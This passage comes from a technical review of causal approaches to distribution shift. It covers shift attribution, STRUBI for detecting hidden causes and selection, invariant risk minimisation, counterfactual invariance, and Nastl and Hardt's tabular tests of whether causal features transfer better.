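Their main example is revenue, which is price multiplied by units sold. Price also affects how many units sell, so they learn that relation from the old period and use it to predict sales at the new prices. They attribute the gap between actual and predicted sales to a change in the sales mechanism.

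This takes much less computation. Their system covers more than 130 business measures for an online marketplace, and one analysis took 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the Shapley method. They also found that even with the correct graph, the Shapley estimates were unreliable with about 30 observations, the equivalent of a month of daily figures.

The argument about impossible orders is less convincing. A cause takes its value before its effect does, but their mechanisms can change in any order. For example, the course could have improved a year before more students enrolled. The simulations can't show which order is right either, because Zhou and colleagues count the upstream-first split as the true one. Reporting the whole range, from 0.16 to 0.24 for attendance, would be more informative unless the analyst has a reason to prefer one order.

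Even imperfect attribution can be more useful than looking for the variables that shifted most, because a variable can shift when only its causes have changed. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (Song, Mueller and Manatakis, 2026) presents COAST, which uses attribution to choose targets for intervention. In simulated networks of 100 variables with 1, 5 or 10 altered, COAST recovered 100%, 99% and 95% of the altered variables, while ranking variables by the size of their own shift recovered 60%, 40% and 24%. The improvement isn't due to attribution alone, since COAST also searches over combinations of interventions. In data on 36 genes in melanoma cells, COAST ranked the disabled gene first in all three cases studied.

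### From a changed variable to a model's error

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the same idea to the errors of a fixed model. For them, v(T) is the rise in the model's average error when only the mechanisms in T change. Nobody has data from such a mixture of old and new mechanisms, so they reweight the old examples:

1. For each mechanism in T, train one classifier to guess the environment from the variable and its direct causes, and another to guess it from the causes alone.
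2. Divide the first classifier's odds that an example is from the new environment by the second classifier's odds. This estimates how much more probable the variable's value is under the new mechanism.
3. Multiply these ratios over all the mechanisms in T, and use the product as the example's weight.

As with other reweighting, this fails if the new environment contains values that never occurred in the old one.

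For the coloured digits, the error of the rule that follows colour rises by 0.8. Only the mechanism of colour has changed, so colour accounts for the whole increase, with or without label noise. DISDE, which uses no graph, split the same increase very differently depending on whether there was label noise.

A wrong graph can undo this advantage. At the clinic with the epidemic, the fever rule lost 4.5 points of accuracy. If the arrow correctly runs from flu to fever, the whole loss comes from the change in P(flu). Reversing the arrow means attributing 0.4 points of the loss to the fever rate and 4.1 to P(flu | fever), as if the way fever causes flu had changed. Zhang and colleagues note that observational data generally can't reveal the direction of the arrows, so it has to come from other knowledge.

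They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained at four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to four in the South. To create a shift with a known source, they removed some older patients from the training data. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this increase (0.0108) to age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the performance loss shrank by 36.6%. Retraining changes the model, so the two percentages need not match, but they are close enough to suggest that the estimate for age is reasonable, though there is no similar check on the remaining 70%.

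### Hidden causes and selection

These attribution methods assume that the data include every relevant variable. A hidden cause can make an unchanged mechanism look changed. With many variables and environments, the pattern of apparent changes can help reveal the hidden cause.

In June 2026, Nanavati and colleagues set out conditions under which it does. They assume that true changes are independent of each other and rare, meaning that any given mechanism is the same in most pairs of environments. Variables that repeatedly appear to change together then probably share a hidden source. Suppose there is exactly one hidden variable, and only its mechanism differs between two environments. They prove that, apart from coincidental parameter values, the apparent changes follow one of two patterns:

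- If the hidden variable is a common cause, its direct effects appear to change and nothing else does. Its influence on later variables passes through those effects, and the tests hold them fixed.
- If the hidden variable determines which cases enter the data, all its recorded ancestors appear to change. These are the variables that influence selection directly or through others.

For example, suppose W causes both X and Y. If a hidden cause of X and Y shifts, only the mechanisms for X and Y appear to change. If selection based on X + Y shifts, the mechanisms for all three variables appear to change.

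Their algorithm, STRUBI, takes a causal graph of the recorded variables and looks for these patterns:

1. For each variable and each pair of environments, test whether the variable's distribution given its recorded direct causes differs.
2. For each variable, group together the environments where the test found no difference.
3. Compare the groupings of every two variables using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.
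4. Collect variables with similar groupings into sets. If the average score within a set is below 0.1, report no bias.
5. Otherwise, compute the set's *coverage*, which is the number of variables in the set divided by the number in the set and all its ancestors combined. Report selection if the coverage is at least 0.6 and a hidden common cause if it is lower.

The last step can mistake a hidden common cause for selection. In the example, selection gives a coverage of 3/3, and a hidden cause of X and Y gives 2/3. Both are above 0.6, so STRUBI would classify both as selection. If the affected variables have no recorded ancestors outside their set, a hidden common cause gives a coverage of 1, just as selection does. Nanavati and colleagues argue that selection is then often the simpler explanation, but it may still be wrong.

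### How far the assumptions can bend

Nanavati and colleagues simulated 25 graphs at each of six sizes, from 3 to 13 variables, with 500 cases per environment and twice as many environments as variables. STRUBI classified the biases perfectly when they gave it the true groupings. When it had to estimate the groupings, it made errors, but it did about as well with a graph learned from the data as with the true one. It outperformed five other methods by a wide margin at detecting hidden variables, finding the affected variables and identifying the type of bias.

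The simulations favoured STRUBI in two ways. They excluded hidden causes whose effects included all of those effects' ancestors, the case that coverage can't resolve. The recorded variables' mechanisms also changed at most a quarter as often as the hidden variable's. If the published formula rounds down, as it appears to, the recorded variables' mechanisms never changed in the simulations with a hidden variable. STRUBI performed worse when these mechanisms changed more often.

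Real changes may also not be independent. A company might raise its prices and cut its advertising together whenever its profits fall. Both mechanisms would then change in the same environments, and STRUBI could report a hidden variable or selection when the only cause was the company's policy. The groupings also carry little information if nearly every mechanism changes in nearly every environment. STRUBI still did well when changes occurred in up to 80% of the simulated environments, so it seems to tolerate fairly frequent changes.

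With few environments, coincidences are common. There are only three ways to split four environments into two pairs, so two unrelated variables that each split them this way have a 1 in 3 chance of matching. For ten environments split into two groups of five, the chance is 1 in 126. In the simulations, performance improved as the number of environments rose from half to three times the number of variables.

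Low statistical power can produce a wrong answer as well as a missing one. Selection often affects distant ancestors only slightly, so a small sample may miss the effect. This lowers the coverage and makes selection look like a hidden common cause. It may also explain why the best coverage threshold rose with the sample size, from 0.46 with 100 cases per environment to 0.60 with 500 and 0.71 with 1,000. The default of 0.6 is therefore not safe for every dataset.

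Errors in the graph affect every method here except invariant causal prediction, which doesn't use one. If an analyst leaves out the arrow from age to blood pressure, the test on blood pressure will flag a changed mechanism whenever the patients' ages change. Holding an effect of the variable fixed can also cause a false alarm, as holding colour fixed did for the label. Holding fixed an extra variable that isn't an effect only reduces statistical power. When Nanavati and colleagues reversed between 10% and 50% of the arrows in five-variable graphs, they judged the loss of performance modest, but it might be greater in larger graphs.

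Engineers have the best chance of getting the graph right when they built the system themselves. Leest and colleagues propose graphs of deployed systems in which software settings and faults, such as the model version or errors in reading log files, are causes of the data that follow. Attribution could then trace a shift to a specific fault. They have not yet tested this, and engineers would still have to rely on judgement for the part of the graph that covers customers and the outside world.

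### Cell signalling

Nanavati and colleagues also tried STRUBI on a well-known dataset with measurements of eleven proteins and other molecules in human immune cells under different treatments. They deleted the protein PKC from the data to create a hidden common cause, which STRUBI correctly detected. It identified three of PKC's four direct effects, as well as two proteins further downstream.

To create selection, they kept only the cells with PKC levels in the top fifth and then deleted the PKC variable. STRUBI detected the selection, and they count six of eight ancestors as recovered. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only ten variables remained and six picked at random would include nearly five of the eight on average.

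On the original data, with nothing deliberately hidden, STRUBI found three pairs of molecules whose mechanisms appeared to change together. Nanavati and colleagues attribute this to known interactions between signalling pathways, which is plausible, but their list of changes covers only nine treatments. The protein Akt changed under two of them and Mek under four, including both of Akt's. If the two proteins were unrelated, an overlap this complete would still occur one time in six. For the other two pairs, the chances are about one in five and one in twelve. Eleven molecules make 55 pairs, so several overlaps like these could arise by chance.

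## Whether causal or invariant features transfer better

A developer who knows which mechanisms are stable can try to build a predictor that relies only on those. The usual advice is to use only the target's direct causes. This is provably the safest choice, but on real data such predictors usually do worse than ordinary ones, even in new environments.

### The worst-case argument

The proof rests on three premises:

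1. The target's mechanism is the same in every environment.
2. The inputs include all the target's direct causes.
3. The relation between the target and any other feature may change without limit.

The conclusion is that a predictor using only the causes has the lowest worst-case error, meaning the error in whichever environment suits it least. Zuo and Wang write this for squared error as

f_causal ∈ argmin_f sup_P E_P[(Y − f(C, X))²],

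where C stands for the causes, X for the other features, and P ranges over all distributions that leave the target's mechanism alone. The result also assumes that the mechanism is a function of the causes plus noise.

The coloured digits show why this holds. A rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time, however the colours behave. If each colour is chosen by a coin toss, colour is useless, so no rule can be right more than 75% of the time. The shape rule therefore has the highest accuracy that any rule can guarantee across all environments.

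So the third premise is stronger than necessary, because the proof requires only one environment in which the other features add nothing. Without one, the proof fails. If colour matched the label in at least 80% of images in every environment, a rule that follows colour would always be at least 80% accurate, and shape alone would have lower worst-case accuracy.

### What the guarantee costs

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the guarantee requires accepting much larger errors in the training environments. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the target is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and an effect of the target is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least squares on the pooled data gives the rule X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, which puts almost all its weight on the effect. The causal rule uses X₁ alone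 as its prediction of Y.

| Environment | Squared error, causal rule | Squared error, pooled rule |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10 (training) | 10 | 0.92 |
| σ² = 20 (training) | 20 | 0.96 |
| σ² = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ stuck at 1,000,000 | 10 | about 880 billion |

The causal rule's error is 11 to 21 times larger in training. It has the lower error if σ² falls below about 0.88 or if something breaks X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues want protection against every environment that changes the inputs, including hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun. A developer who expects the next hospital to resemble the last ten would have to accept much higher error to get that protection.

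### How often the premises hold

The first premise fails whenever the target's mechanism changes, as it did when the guideline for high blood pressure changed. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, point out that social scientists expect this. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

The second premise is probably the least realistic. Few datasets record every cause of the outcome, and if a hidden cause shifts, as in the nursing-home example, the causal predictor loses its guarantee even though the mechanism has not changed.

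Many non-causal relations are fairly stable. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that if a common cause affects both a feature and the target through fixed biological mechanisms, a model that uses the feature may transfer well to other groups of people. Grey hair doesn't cause hearing loss, but ageing causes both in much the same way in most places. The new population also needs a similar mix of ages, because the strength of the correlation depends on it. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift.

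Whether causal features transfer better is therefore an empirical question about which shifts happen in practice, though none of this refutes the proof.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Photographs consist of pixels, so developers can't select causes from a list of features. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to learn the stable features instead. Unstable correlations often vary between training environments, and IRM uses this variation to detect them. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the link between cows and grass is suspect. Developers normally pool and shuffle their data, which discards this information.

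IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment.

In the original Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 90% of images in the first training environment and 80% in the second. If Φ keeps colour, the best classifier gives a red image a 90% chance of label 1 in the first environment and 80% in the second. No single classifier w is best in both, so a Φ that keeps colour violates the constraint. If Φ keeps only shape, the best classifier gives the higher digits a 75% chance of label 1 in both environments. A Φ that keeps nothing would also satisfy the constraint, but one that keeps shape has a lower loss.

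Searching over all such pairs is hard, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Φ is now the whole predictor and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If stretching or shrinking all the predictions would lower the loss in some environment, the predictor isn't optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

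For the pooled rule in the regression example, the derivative is +0.59 where σ² = 10 and −0.59 where σ² = 20. Shrinking the predictions would help in the first environment, and stretching them would help in the second. The derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ordinary training produces this rule, but their squares don't cancel. For the causal rule, both derivatives are zero. Even so, the objective is lower for the causal rule than for the pooled one only when the weight λ exceeds about 41, because the causal rule predicts much worse in training.

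### Where it works and where it doesn't

IRM can only detect variation that is present in the training data. If colour matched the label in 90% of images in both environments, colour would pass IRM's test, just as shape would. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, describes the assumption that the training data contain this variation as crucial, and deliberately varies the correlations between training environments.

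A small penalty is also weak evidence that a predictor is invariant, because the penalty only constrains the predictor where there are training examples. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that has a penalty close to zero because it behaves like the best invariant one on almost all the training data. On test data far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinary ERM predictor almost everywhere.

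*OoD-Bench* (Ye et al., 2021) compared 16 training methods, including ERM, on the three image datasets it had classified as dominated by correlation shift. The pattern in its results has held up since.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| Best of the other 14 | 56.3% | 87.5% | 74.3% |

IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST, the dataset its inventors made to demonstrate the problem, but stayed well below the 75% that a classifier using only shape would reach. IRM did slightly worse than ERM on CelebA, and the difference on NICO was within the margin of error. No other method gained much on CelebA or NICO. All the methods also had an advantage on Colored MNIST and CelebA, because Ye and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test environment, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

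The CelebA result is consistent with IRM's purpose. IRM addresses cases where an unstable feature improves the best possible predictor for the training data, as colour does when labels are noisy. In CelebA, hair colour determines the label, so ERM's reliance on gender has a different source, which IRM's constraint doesn't target. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a later variant for such cases that also limits how much information the representation may carry.

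The same paper reports that IRM gained little over ERM in a case study on natural language inference, and that its performance depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now agrees in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for it was limited. He blames difficult optimisation and uninformative labels, since a label provides only a few bits of information about which mechanism a predictor should learn. He suggests asking a language model the same question in several contexts and keeping what the answers share, but he has only sketched this idea and hasn't tested it.

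### Counterfactual invariance

IRM needs several environments but doesn't require the spurious feature to be identified. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes one environment and a recorded variable Z that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to infer a reviewer's rating from the text.

Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

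f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Replacing a comedy actor's name with a romantic lead's in a film review shouldn't change the predicted rating. Nobody can observe both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues look for a consequence of this requirement that they can check with ordinary data. That consequence depends on the direction of causation.

Suppose first that the label causes the features. For example, a reviewer's rating and the film's genre both affect the text of the review. If 70% of romantic comedies and 30% of horror films in the data have good ratings (invented figures), a perfect predictor gives good ratings to 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its predictions are correlated with genre, as they should be, but among films with the same true rating they don't depend on genre. So the right constraint is that f(X) is independent of Z *given Y*. Requiring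 unconditional independence would force the predictor to discard information about the rating.

Now suppose the features cause the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Book reviews may be more positive than others, and book buyers may vote more generously, so sentiment predicts votes through a common cause. If clear writing is equally common in positive and negative reviews, a predictor based on clarity is independent of sentiment, and plain independence is the right constraint. Conditioning on the votes would create a false correlation between clarity and sentiment. A review can be rated helpful because it is clear or because book buyers are generous, so among helpful reviews, the negative ones will tend to be clearer. This is Berkson's paradox again, with votes as the common effect.

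(The common cause matters here. If the correlation comes from how cases enter the data, and sentiment adds nothing once the rest of the text is known, the constraint given Y is correct in this direction too.)

Veitch and colleagues added each constraint as a penalty when training BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In the first test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a meaningless signal correlated with the rating. Flipping the signal changed 1.4% of predictions under the correct penalty and 2.8% under the best version of the wrong one. With real adjectives, the wrong penalty made a model of the first kind more sensitive to sentiment than no penalty did. When they changed the correlation between sentiment and votes, the ordinary model's accuracy fell below chance in one test environment. Models with the correct penalty stayed much more accurate there but were slightly less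 accurate in the original environment.

The method can use effects of the target. In the film example, all the text is an effect of the rating, so a predictor restricted to causes couldn't use any of it. This is an advantage over the causal recipe, but someone has to identify and record Z and know the direction of causation. The constraints are also necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy them without being counterfactually invariant. The invariant predictor also doesn't always have the best worst-case performance, because it discards any part of the input that Z influences, even a part that would help in every environment.

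### Sixteen tables

All these results concern images and text. In tables, each column has a name, so one can directly test the advice to use only causal features. Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural split into environments.

They sorted the columns of each table using published research and, for some tasks, advice from a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, they classed education, sex, marital status and former smoking as *causal*. They classed obesity and diet as *arguably causal*, because a diagnosis can also change how people eat and what they weigh, and high blood pressure and health insurance as effects of diabetes. The causal sets often contained very few columns.

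| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They then trained about 42,000 models with a wide range of methods. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the original and the new environments. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and models that used only the causal features came last.

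Causal features' low accuracy was rarely offset by a smaller drop in accuracy under transfer. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and with causal features in only one, hospital mortality. In that task, the causal model was stable because it predicted the majority outcome for nearly everyone. Causal models did roughly the same in seven of the 16 tasks.

In all five tasks with features that are effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction in six tasks, and it selected any features as causes in only one of them.

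A model with five inputs is unlikely to outperform one with 7,491, whether or not the five are causes, so this comparison is uneven. But anyone who follows the advice and keeps only features that are almost certainly causes will also end up with very few. The comparison with the larger, arguably causal sets is closer to a test of causality itself, and in that comparison the drops in accuracy were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks. The results also don't depend heavily on how any single feature was classified. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task, and found exceptions only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. Accuracy in the new environment improved there when they removed the feature recording which skill the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

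Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, offer two explanations for results like these. The available environments often don't reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, the invariant features may predict the target poorly.

### The reply

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the income, public health insurance and voting datasets, three of those where the gap was largest. Using Nastl and Hardt's own plots of concept shift for each feature, they found that many features labelled causal were among the least stable. Place of birth and race shifted strongly in the income data, as did age in the insurance data. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are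 hidden common causes, and that a model with access to all those stable features was bound to perform better.

They also ran a simulation in which the target is

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r holds the others, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in testing, the model that uses everything wins, and with s = −1, the causal one does. If x and r are uncorrelated and average zero, the break-even point is s = ½, so the association has to lose half its strength before dropping r pays. The example is an odd choice, though. Read as a mechanism, the equation makes r a cause of y, and what changes between training and testing is the target's own mechanism.

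The reply is right about why the causal models lost. The premises of the worst-case argument didn't hold in these tables, so the models' failure isn't evidence against the proof. However, Nastl and Hardt say much the same, and they dispute how realistic the premises are. The reply supports them on that point. It also doesn't show that they mislabelled any features, since hidden causes can make even a genuine cause look unstable.

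Checking stability before choosing features, as Machlanski and colleagues recommend, is sensible but requires labelled data from more than one environment. A developer who does this is selecting features for stability, and whether they are causal hardly matters. The reply doesn't include a real dataset on which causal features transfer better. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest looking for one in two medical tasks, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

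Causal knowledge may work better as a mild preference than as a filter. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features. On US census data, it retained 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A competing method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw columns in two of the three cases. This suggests that building new features from correlations is risky, but whether to keep non-causal columns already in the data is a separate question.

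### When a proxy is worth keeping

Zuo and Wang explain with a small model why dropping non-causal features can hurt. The target has two causes,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,

but only C₂ is in the data. There is also a non-causal feature,

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

The causes and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. X doesn't affect Y, but X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, so X and C₂ together work as a proxy for the missing cause, C₁.

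A causal predictor uses C₂ alone. Its error is the variance of C₁ plus the noise in Y, or 2. A predictor that gives X a weight of 0.5 guesses C₂ + 0.5(X + C₂). If the noise in X has variance q and the mean of C₁ hasn't moved, its error is

0.25 + 0.25q + 1,

which is 1.5 at the original q = 1. Breaking the proxy means raising q.

| Noise variance in X, q | Variance of X minus variance of C₂ | Error without X | Error with X |
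|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 18 | 2 | 5.5 |

Dropping X reduces the error only when X's variance exceeds that of C₂ by more than 4, which requires the noise to more than triple. If the noise stays the same and the mean of C₁ rises by 2, the causal predictor's error rises to 6, compared with 2.5 for the predictor that uses X. The causal predictor is more sensitive to this shift because it has no information about C₁, the hidden cause. In this model, the benefit of keeping X grows as the mean of C₁ moves further from its original value.

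### Choosing inputs from unlabelled data

The middle column of the table contains only quantities that a developer can measure without any labels. Zuo and Wang built a method on this, *environment-adaptive covariate selection*:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, summarise the inputs, for example by their variances and correlations, and measure every predictor's error.
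3. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose the predictor with the lowest error from the summary alone.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled cases and use the predictor that the selector picks.

No one has to specify which inputs are causes, but the proxy must fail in some training environments for the selector to learn when to drop it.

In simulations of the model above, the method's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for always dropping it. With very noisy targets and few training environments, the method's error was 2.80, worse than the 2.49 for always keeping X.

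The gains on real data were smaller. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, treating each day as an environment. Their method had a squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares. Invariant causal prediction had an error of 47.44 because it found no stable set of inputs and so predicted the average. A more flexible method, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary, had the lowest error, at 30.37.

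For income in US states and Puerto Rico, the new method's error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for least squares. This 0.4% improvement is far smaller than the variation between groups of states. The flexible rival did about equally well, at 0.6134. But when Zuo and Wang gave it a simpler, fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. A method that can only choose between fixed predictors, or average them, can't make this kind of error.

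### Shifts that leave identical traces

Sometimes no summary of the inputs can help. The simulations above added noise only to C₂ or X, and shifted only the mean of C₁. Suppose C₁ can also become more variable, or the mean of X can shift on its own. The table uses the same predictors as before.

| Shift | What the inputs show | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ becomes more variable (variance +8) | variance of X rises by 8 | 10 | 3.5 |
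| X becomes noisier (variance +8) | variance of X rises by 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 4 | mean of X rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Mean of X rises by 4, C₁ unchanged | mean of X rises by 4 | 2 | 5.5 |

Within each pair, C₂ and X have the same joint distribution after either shift, yet the developer should keep X in one case and drop it in the other. A hospital has this problem when the results of a blood test start to vary more. The patients may really differ more than they used to, which makes the test more useful, or the machine may be faulty. Any method that uses only unlabelled inputs will make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Zuo and Wang confirmed this in simulations and noted that the flexible rival method has the same limit.

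A few labels would be enough to tell the two cases in a pair apart. In the first pair, 20 labelled patients would nearly always be enough, because the error without X is five times as large in one case as in the other. Kostin and colleagues study this situation for linear regression. The developer has plenty of data from the old environment, a few labelled cases from the new one, and a list of candidate feature sets that might be invariant. Their example is predicting skin cancer in a new population. One candidate set contains only causes of the disease, and the other adds a symptom whose relationship to the disease may have changed.

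They prove that n labelled cases are enough to find the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by at least log(number of candidates)/n, ignoring constant factors. This also requires enough old data and a limited change in the inputs. Ordinary cross-validation may need a gap closer to 1/√n, which for 100 cases is about ten times as large. If the gap is below the log(number of candidates)/n threshold, no method can reliably pick the better candidate. Large changes in mechanisms tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the environments differ a lot. When the gap is too small to detect, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error.
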